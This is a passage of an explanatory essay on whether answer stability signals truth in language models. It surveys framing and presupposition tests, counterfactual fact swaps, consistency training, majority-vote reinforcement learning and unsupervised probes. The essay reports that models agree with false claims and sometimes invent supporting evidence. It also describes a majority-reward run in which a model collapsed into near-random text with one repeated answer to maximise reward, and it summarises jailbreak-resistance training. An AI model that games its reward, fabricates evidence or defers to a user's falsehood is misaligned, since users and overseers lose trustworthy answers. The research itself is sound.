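Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, accept much of this conclusion for a different reason. Standard theories of choice assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Real preferences are often vaguer. Someone might value a mug at between $5 and $10 but have no exact price at which they would be indifferent to selling it. Values can also conflict, as in Sartre's example of a young man torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. If neither option ranks above the other and no third option is better, a person who switches between them when the description changes is inconsistent,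 but neither choice is a mistake.

Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, object that Bermúdez conflates preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. On their view, Agamemnon wants to obey the goddess and wants his daughter to live, and he faces a terrible but ordinary trade-off between the two. This seems the simpler account of Agamemnon, who fully understands his options and still has to choose. It doesn't rule out Sher and McKenzie's point that some trade-offs may have no single correct resolution.

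These arguments don't justify changing the answer to a question of fact when the framing changes. If a user asks a model whether to give up a job to look after a parent, the advice might reasonably depend on whether the user stresses duty or ambition, although a good adviser would bring up both, but the model should give the same estimate of what a nursing home costs in either case.

### Questions that presuppose a falsehood

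A new framing can also change the question but still involve the same fact. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how many people live in London, the capital of France. The question is now about population, so "Paris" would not answer it, but a good reply would still correct the mistake.

One study tested Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, on 25 facts, using five prompts per fact that introduced the same falsehood in different ways. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts (23.2%) incorrectly, and most of these errors came from one type of prompt.

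| How the prompt introduced the falsehood | Wrong answers out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Presupposed it | 18 |
| Said that most people agree with it | 4 |
| Cited an invented source | 3 |
| Stated it as a premise | 3 |
| Asked a leading question | 1 |

The model usually had some access to the correct fact. In 25 of the 29 errors, a method that translates its internal activity into words ranked the correct name among the top ten. When Davide and Collovà removed the part of that activity associated with the false name, the model corrected 11 of those 25 answers and did worse on three. Removing a random part instead corrected none of them.

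Davide and Collovà say that the question and the invitation to correct the falsehood were the same in all five types of prompt. But in their own example, the question in the presupposing prompt is about London's population, while the question in the others is about the truth of the disputed fact. The model may have repeated the falsehood because the prompt presupposed it, or because the question was about something else. A tester could separate these explanations by stating openly that London is the capital of France and then asking for its population. The results also come from a single small model, so they are weak evidence of how often larger ones make this mistake.

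In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) ran a much larger test with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They put each claim into five requests, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim and cites evidence. Even with reasoning switched on, the models, which included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims, averaged over the five requests. For the most forceful request, they failed to challenge between 37% and 70%.

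More forceful requests made the models agree more often with both true and false claims. Agreement with a forceful user is therefore poor evidence that the user is right. The most forceful requests also changed the purpose of the answer by asking for an article in support of the claim. That may excuse a one-sided answer, but not made-up evidence, which Sathyanathan and colleagues found in about 12% of the 240 failures they read closely.

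A model can challenge more false claims by disagreeing more often in general. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 54.7% to 67.2% on false claims but fell from 76.8% to 69.8% on true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, which is better evidence that reasoning helped it distinguish true claims from false ones. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) similarly reports that checking presuppositions poorly makes models worse at answering questions in general.

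### Belief that follows the truth

A model can pass all these tests on a particular claim and still hold to it for reasons that have nothing to do with whether it is true. The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the link between belief and truth central to his account of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On a simple version of that account, a person knows a claim if:

1. The claim is true.
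2. The person believes it.
3. If the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If the claim were true, the person would believe it.

The fourth condition adds to the first two by also covering situations slightly different from the actual one. You fail it if you believe something true but would have stopped believing it after talking to a different neighbour.

Nozick added that we should hold the person's method fixed when we imagine these situations. In his example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, her family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. She still knows he is well, because she found out by looking at him, and looking would have shown her if he were ill.

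A model that keeps a correct answer through many rewordings meets part of the fourth condition, because the circumstances vary while the facts stay the same. The third condition requires *sensitivity to the facts*, meaning the answer would change if the facts did. Rewording can't test this, because magnesium remains lighter than aluminium however we phrase the question.

We can ask where a model got its answer about magnesium's density, even though we can't make magnesium denser to see whether the answer changes. If magnesium had been denser than aluminium, handbooks based on measurements would have listed it as denser, and a model that learned from them would now give a different answer. A model that learned from blogs copying one another might give the same answer in either case.

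Nozick recognised that the third condition cannot rule out any true belief in mathematics, because there is no possible situation in which, for example, 7 + 5 is not 12. A tester can still change the numbers in a problem and check whether the model's method gives the right result for the new ones.

### Changing the words, then the facts

When the prompt supplies the facts, testers can vary them directly. In a paired test, they first reword the prompt without changing the facts, and the answer should stay the same. Then they change a relevant fact, keeping the wording almost the same, and the answer should change.

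Suppose a prompt lists the densities of four invented alloys and asks which is lightest, and the answer is alloy A. A tester first rewords the question, then separately swaps the densities of A and B, which makes B the right answer. A program that always answers "alloy A" passes the first test and fails the second. The tester should count correct new answers and not just changes, because a program that chooses at random changes its answer in 75% of the swapped versions but gives the right new answer in only 25% of them.

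Invented alloys are better for this than real metals. If the list gave magnesium a higher density than aluminium, one model might follow the list and another might correct it. Either response could be right, depending on whether the question was about the list or the metals.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests whether models have memorised the answers to school mathematics problems in eleven languages by altering the problems in two ways. One version changes a single number so that the old answer becomes wrong. The other paraphrases and reorders the problem but keeps all the numbers. For the first version, the paper records how often a model still gives the old answer. A low rate is evidence against memorisation, but a model that had started to guess would also have a low rate.

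*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to models that rate how well a caption fits a picture. If *s*(*I*, *c*) is the rating for picture *I* and caption *c*, and *c*′ is a paraphrase of the caption, the invariance error is the average of

|*s*(*I*, *c*) − *s*(*I*, *c*′)|.

A second score is the share of cases in which a program rates the correct caption higher than one with the wrong object, colour or number. A program that rated every caption the same would get a perfect first score but zero on the second.

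An answer may change when a fact is edited without the fact being the reason, since any small edit might have had the same effect. *Compared to What?* (2026) addresses this in medical cases by comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same proportion of the text. Changing a patient's gender may take one word, so the matching paraphrase also changes one word. If changing the gender altered the advice in 8% of cases and the paraphrase altered it in 7%, we could attribute only about one percentage point to gender. Good matches are harder to find for large edits, and two of the four kinds of edit typically changed more than half of the text.

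The tester also has to decide whether the fact should matter. A person's sex is relevant to some medical questions but not to most requests for help with a cover letter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore takes pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and labels each pair by whether the difference matters for the task.

When a model has to recall the facts itself, the tester can change the list of candidates. Aluminium is the lightest of aluminium, titanium and steel, but adding magnesium to the list should change the answer to magnesium. A model that answers "aluminium" both times has not taken the new candidate into account. This test is similar to the discriminant check on melting points, but it changes the candidates instead of the property.

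### Models that miss a relevant change

Models can keep giving a familiar answer to a puzzle after a change in the wording has made it wrong. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so "Friday" can simply mean the day.

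Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the real riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people recruited through Princeton University got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

Memorization seems to be part of the explanation. Given the first 40% of each riddle, the models could reproduce up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

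The question's wording gave the models some reason to expect a trick. By Sher and McKenzie's reasoning, a person who asks how something is possible has probably noticed a puzzle. But the human participants read the same wording and mostly gave the plain answer, and the scoring accepted unexpected answers if they fitted the facts. None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the altered detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro had much less trouble than the rest.

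*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same kind of error in eleven models that solved well-known logic puzzles almost perfectly but did worse than people on altered versions. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) uses 215 pairs of simple problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level, in which one version has a small but crucial change. In one example, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, recited the usual solution and overlooked the change. When these models give a stable answer to a familiar puzzle, they could be recognising the puzzle rather than working it out.

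Models that interpret images can make a similar mistake by relying on the question instead of the picture. *PSF-Med* tested for this in three models that answer questions about chest X-rays. It reworded the questions, replaced the X-rays with blank images, and swapped in X-rays from other patients.

| Model | Answer changed after rewording | Answer unchanged with a blank image | Answer changed with another patient's X-ray |
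|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B was the most stable under rewording and also appeared to depend least on the X-ray. *PSF-Med* concludes that some of its stability may come from expectations about the text, and recommends testing both kinds of change. However, three models are too few to establish a general trade-off. On a wider set of questions about X-rays from the same hospital, single paraphrases changed MedGemma-27B's answers more often than MedGemma-4B's (10.6% versus 6.7%). In a separate analysis of 200 X-rays, models paid less attention to the diseased area when their answers changed under rewording, the opposite of what we would expect if stability came from ignoring the image.

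The last two columns are also hard to interpret without knowing how common each condition was. Suppose 10% of patients have the condition. Two patients chosen at random would differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so a perfect reader of X-rays would change its answer after only 18% of the swaps. If the same reader answered "no" whenever the image was blank, 90% of its answers would stay the same. MedGemma-27B's figures are close to these, so they don't by themselves show that it neglects the X-ray. A tester would learn more by choosing pairs of X-rays with different correct answers, because a model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong about one of them.

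## What happens when models are trained to be consistent

Developers have good reasons to train models to answer consistently. Contradictory advice is a nuisance to users, and the training needs no answer key because the model's own answers supply the target. But it can make wrong answers more stable along with right ones, so stability may become weaker evidence that an answer is true.

### Why stability can become weaker evidence

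Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Its right answers are stable 70% of the time and its wrong ones 10% of the time, so a right answer is 7 times as likely to be stable as a wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 7). After consistency training, the model gets 700 questions right. Right answers are now stable 95% of the time and wrong ones 80%, so the ratio falls to about 1.2.

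| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 700 |
| Stable and right | 420 | 665 |
| Stable and wrong | 40 | 240 |
| Share of stable answers that are right | 91% | 73% |

The model has improved, but its stable answers have become less reliable. A user who accepts the stable answers and sends the rest to an expert would accept 40 wrong answers before training and 240 after it.

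This can happen because training removes disagreement whether or not the majority answer is right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "magnesium", to seven wordings of the metals question and "aluminium" to three. Training it to be consistent corrects those three. If it instead answers "aluminium" to seven and "magnesium" to three, the same training turns three right answers into wrong ones and creates a persistent error. Agreement rises to 100% in both cases.

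The likelihood ratio doesn't have to fall. If training had left wrong answers stable only 10% of the time, the ratio would have risen to 9.5. To find out how training changed the ratio, a tester needs questions with known answers that the developers did not use in training. The tester can use these to measure again the model's accuracy, how often its right answers are stable, and how often its wrong ones are. It is best to do this separately for each kind of framing, because training a model to resist a user's opinion may have little effect on how it responds to paraphrases.

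### Training on agreement between prompts

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on classification questions, each put into 4 to 15 prompt templates. If the model gives the same label under more than half of a question's templates, that label becomes the training target for all of them. Otherwise the method skips the question. The method also finds the templates under which the model is most confident in the majority label, and trains the model to move its probabilities under the other templates towards those. The training uses no correct labels, although the researchers used some to choose between trained versions of the model.

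Across 11 datasets, average pairwise agreement between templates rose from 66.9% to 78.5%. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 47.5 to 56.5 out of 100. The table shows four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 50.9% | 77.0% | 35.4 | 70.3 |
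| ANLI R2 (whether one text follows from another) | 52.8% | 67.6% | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.3% | 75.2% | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same sense twice) | 85.0% | 87.0% | 11.5 | 10.0 |

On HellaSwag, agreement and performance improved together. On WSC and WiC, agreement rose slightly and F1 fell slightly, which Hejabi and colleagues attribute to unreliable majority answers on tasks where the original model was weak. These changes are small and could be noise. Neither agreement nor F1 measures how often wrong answers are stable, so we can't calculate the likelihood ratio from them.

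Training for consistency generally raised agreement even on templates that the model never saw in training. When the researchers trained the model on one dataset and tested it on another, agreement rose by 7.5 points on average. This is good for users, but it means that a stable answer may be weaker evidence of truth than it was before such training, even when a tester uses new templates.

### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

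In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues use the model's own answer to a plain question as the training target, rather than a majority vote. They add a remark to the question in which the user favours a wrong option, and train the model to give the same response as it did without the remark. In a variant, they train the model's internal activations to match those for the plain question, without training on any responses.

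After the standard version of this training, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, avoided the user's wrong suggestion 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 81.4% to 82.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided the wrong suggestion 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 89.1%.

The training made the models less sycophantic but hardly changed how often they were right when the user expressed no opinion. Gemma still got about 18% of these plain questions wrong. Irpan and colleagues point out that, unlike one earlier method, theirs also enforces consistency on questions the model gets wrong. If a model answers "aluminium" to the plain question about metals, this training teaches it to keep that answer when a user suggests magnesium. Checking whether an answer survives the user's disagreement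 is then a much weaker test of whether it is true.

The researchers acknowledge that their approach assumes the model behaves well on the plain prompt and could make a model consistently unsafe. They also applied it to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, keeping only harmful requests that the model had refused in plain form. Taking the same precaution with factual questions would mean keeping only those the model answers correctly, which requires an answer key.

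They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. After the jailbreak training, the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test, but the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests that the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. The sycophancy test used only wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the trained models would still accept a correct one.

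### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely. For mathematics problems, the reward usually depends on an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced the key with a vote. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded every solution that reached the most common answer.

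At first this worked about as well as training with correct answers. On two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems was roughly double its original accuracy and close to what training with correct answers achieved. On the third, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the reward rose sharply. The model had started to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which earns full reward just as it earns a perfect score on consistency measures.

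The results also depend on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found lasting gains from the majority reward only in a model with extra mathematical training. A more general model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps. A small Llama model benefited after the researchers trained it on worked reasoning, and benefited more when they also trained it on additional mathematical text.

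Even without a collapse, the reward can make a wrong answer to a particular question more stable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, training of this kind pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that the pressure on dissenting answers grows as agreement does. In a common training algorithm called GRPO, the size of each update depends on how far an answer's reward is from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If a share *v* of the answers match the majority, each of those counts for

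√[(1 − *v*) / *v*]

and each dissenting answer for

−√[*v* / (1 − *v*)].

With an even split, these are 1 and −1. If 31 of 32 answers are "aluminium" and one is "magnesium", the correct answer, each "aluminium" counts for 0.18 and the "magnesium" for −5.6, so the training pushes hard against the correct answer.

Rewarding a model for consistency can improve its accuracy, partly because its most common answer is often correct, so making that answer more frequent helps. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) calls this sharpening, and finds that it helps when the model's initial confidence tracks correctness and reinforces errors when it doesn't.

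But sharpening cannot explain why a model's favoured answer sometimes changes from wrong to right. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trace this to how training on one problem affects others. Each update combines hundreds of problems, and they found that a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Errors that push in unrelated directions tend to cancel, while whatever the correct solutions have in common adds up. Random mistakes in up to 30% of the rewards left the average direction of the update intact, but when the mistakes followed a rule based on response length, an error rate of 20% was enough to ruin it.

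They tested the trained model on 134 hard problems it had not trained on. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 and still wrong on the other 53. About 4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong.

On a broader set of 500 problems, single-try accuracy rose by 23.7 points, but majority-vote accuracy over 64 tries rose by only 2.6. Most of the gain therefore came from making individual answers match the majority answer that the model could already produce before training. Training with correct answers raised majority-vote accuracy by 9.9 points.

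Wilson and colleagues also tracked the gap between the average majority reward and accuracy on the training problems. This gap is the share of answers rewarded for matching a wrong majority, minus the share that are correct but unrewarded. It grew from 0.09 to 0.15 under the majority reward, but stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 when the model trained on correct answers. So the majority reward increased agreement on wrong answers even as the model improved. The runs were short and used a single model, Qwen3-4B-Base.

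The researchers expect the majority reward to fail when many errors share a source, such as a widespread misconception. A model that has learned from blogs to confuse "light" with "aluminium" might make related mistakes on many questions about materials, and these mistakes would not cancel out.

Researchers have tried several repairs. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) update the model more cautiously when the vote is split. Their method matched or beat the best rival method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It guards against majorities that would change if the model answered again. They note that it can't correct a wrong answer that wins by a large margin, because such an answer looks reliable.

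*Co-rewarding* (2025) uses rephrased questions as well as the originals, and reports stable voting accuracy in tests where the ordinary majority reward led to a sharp decline. Using both makes collapse less likely, but a misconception that survives rephrasing would still earn a reward. *JURY-RL* uses formal proofs to decide whether to reward the answer with the most votes. The proofs provide evidence from outside the model, but only for questions where someone can state the answer as a theorem.

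### Looking for truth inside the model

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method intended to find out what a model has learned without relying on its answers. CCS gives the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records the internal activations. It then subtracts the "yes" average from each "yes" activation and the "no" average from each "no" activation, to reduce the effect of the added word itself. Finally, it trains a probe to turn the activations into two probabilities, *p*⁺ that "yes" is true and *p*⁻ that "no" is true.

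The training uses no correct answers. It adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible:

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises a probe that answers 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the loss unchanged for a consistent probe, so the researchers need another way to tell which of its outputs means "true".

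Burns and colleagues hoped that a model would represent few features other than truth with this pattern of opposite values. But in 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can fit the pattern perfectly. For example, a probe could output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to one and show no uncertainty, so the loss is zero, which is as low as a probe that tracked the truth could get.

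The proof covers every possible probe, while CCS uses a simple one that can only detect features the model represents in a simple way. The feature it finds therefore depends on the model and the data. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, CCS could detect whether a statement agreed with a character mentioned in the prompt instead of whether it was correct.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to overcome this objection with a stronger kind of consistency. They look for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, which they call *mutual predictability*. It is the sum, over all examples, of

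log P(label of this example | this example and all the other labelled examples).

The search looks for labels that maximise a score, which is a multiple of this sum minus the number of logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both being labelled true. It starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, so that it can escape from a poor set of labels. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

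The table compares the accuracy of CCS with that of Llama models trained on these labels or on labels from people or answer keys.

| Task | CCS | Mutual predictability | Labels from people or answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

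The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because that test targets popular misconceptions. It suggests that consistency across many different questions can bring out correct judgements that a model might not express when asked directly. However, the models may have seen the test during their original training, and Wen and colleagues could not check because they had no access to the training data.

Their method also has clear failures. When they invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing at which of two poems fit it, since nothing in the model connected the sun with quality. When they removed the rule against contradictions from the task of choosing the better reply, the search nearly always ended with the same label on every example.

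*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows theoretically that such methods succeed if the original model already closely approximates the process that produced the data. This result gives no assurance that they will correct false claims that fit together well, such as the teachings of a pseudoscience, if the model has learned to treat them as true.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several other methods, including one related to Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute, on data with a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points.

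In another test, they used public statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when they asked for accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Combining several probes, or adding easy questions with known answers, helped only sometimes. They did not test Wen and colleagues' full method, which might do better. They warn that failures like these could go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods when they had no correct labels to check against.

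### Questions without an answer key

Philosophy is an extreme case of this difficulty. Nobody has an answer key for whether insects are conscious, so developers can't easily reward a model for answering correctly. Caspar Oesterheld has proposed rewarding consistency instead, because people who disagree about the answers often agree about how the answers should relate to each other. For example, evidential decision theory recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a being that predicts your choice. A model should therefore be at least as confident that taking one box is right as it is that the theory is right. Language models can generate and check many such pairs of questions automatically.

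The hope is that a model could satisfy these constraints only by thinking the issues through, and so would become better at philosophy in general. In 2026, Oesterheld reported a small preliminary test of whether consistency and competence are correlated. The test used a dataset in which models score critiques of arguments on philosophical and other conceptual topics, and measured how often they ranked the critiques in the wrong order. Language models lightly reworded the critiques, and Oesterheld approved 398 of the rewrites by hand. A consistent judge should give a critique and its rewrite the same average score.

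Oesterheld sampled each score 20 to 40 times and measured inconsistency by the squared difference between the two averages. To correct for sampling noise, the measure subtracts the sum of the two variances divided by the number of samples. The result is then divided by the variance of the judge's scores across the whole dataset, so that a judge can't lower its measured inconsistency by giving every critique nearly the same score. Suppose the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, each from 20 samples with a variance of 0.04. The squared difference is 0.01, and subtracting 0.08/20 leaves 0.006. If the variance across the dataset is 0.06, the inconsistency is 0.1.

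| Comparison | Correlation between inconsistency and judging error | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 32 models | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| 116 prompt and temperature settings of GPT-5 Nano | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
| 105 prompt and temperature settings of Haiku 3 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

The comparison between models leaves out one model that was about ten times as inconsistent as any other. Including it halves the correlation to 0.19, but the rank correlation stays at about 0.35. More capable models also tend to be better judges, so general ability could explain both consistency and judging ability, but GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

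The comparisons within one model are more relevant to training, since they show whether making that model more consistent might also make it more competent. For GPT-5 Nano, the relationship between consistency and competence was weak but unlikely to be due to chance. If it is roughly linear, the most consistent of 116 settings would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average on consistency, and its judging error would be about 0.6 standard deviations below average (2.5 × 0.24). Picking the most consistent setting would then be a useful way to choose a prompt. For Haiku 3, there was almost no relationship, and Oesterheld could not collect more data because Anthropic had retired the model.

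Choosing among existing prompts also optimizes for agreement much less strongly than training does. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, majority agreement was also correlated with correctness at the start, until the model learned an easier way to produce matching answers. They recommended checking accuracy on problems with known answers and stopping training before accuracy falls. Philosophy has no such problem set for its main questions, though a developer could track related skills, such as spotting invalid arguments or ranking critiques as experts do.

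Another objection is that a model can remove a contradiction by giving up the wrong belief. Suppose it accepts that causing pain without good reason is wrong, that fish feel pain, and that there is nothing wrong with hurting fish for fun. Rejecting any one of these claims would make it consistent and earn the same consistency reward. The model might well drop the claim with the least support in its training text, and its choice would then be better evidence of popular opinion than of which claim is false.

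Consistency training could also make a model sound more certain than it should. Canavan and colleagues applied their methods to a mixture of mathematics solutions and political value judgements, and the methods were about as confident about the value judgements as about the mathematics. A reward that favours firm, matching answers could make this worse. Oesterheld's measure avoids part of the problem because a model can give intermediate scores and still be perfectly consistent, as long as it scores equivalent versions of a question similarly.

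Some consistency is worth having in philosophy even if it does not lead to truth. If a model tells one user that insects are probably conscious and another that they probably aren't, based only on what each seems to believe, it helps neither of them think. Training could make the model's answer consistent, but people would still have to assess its arguments to judge whether that answer was right.
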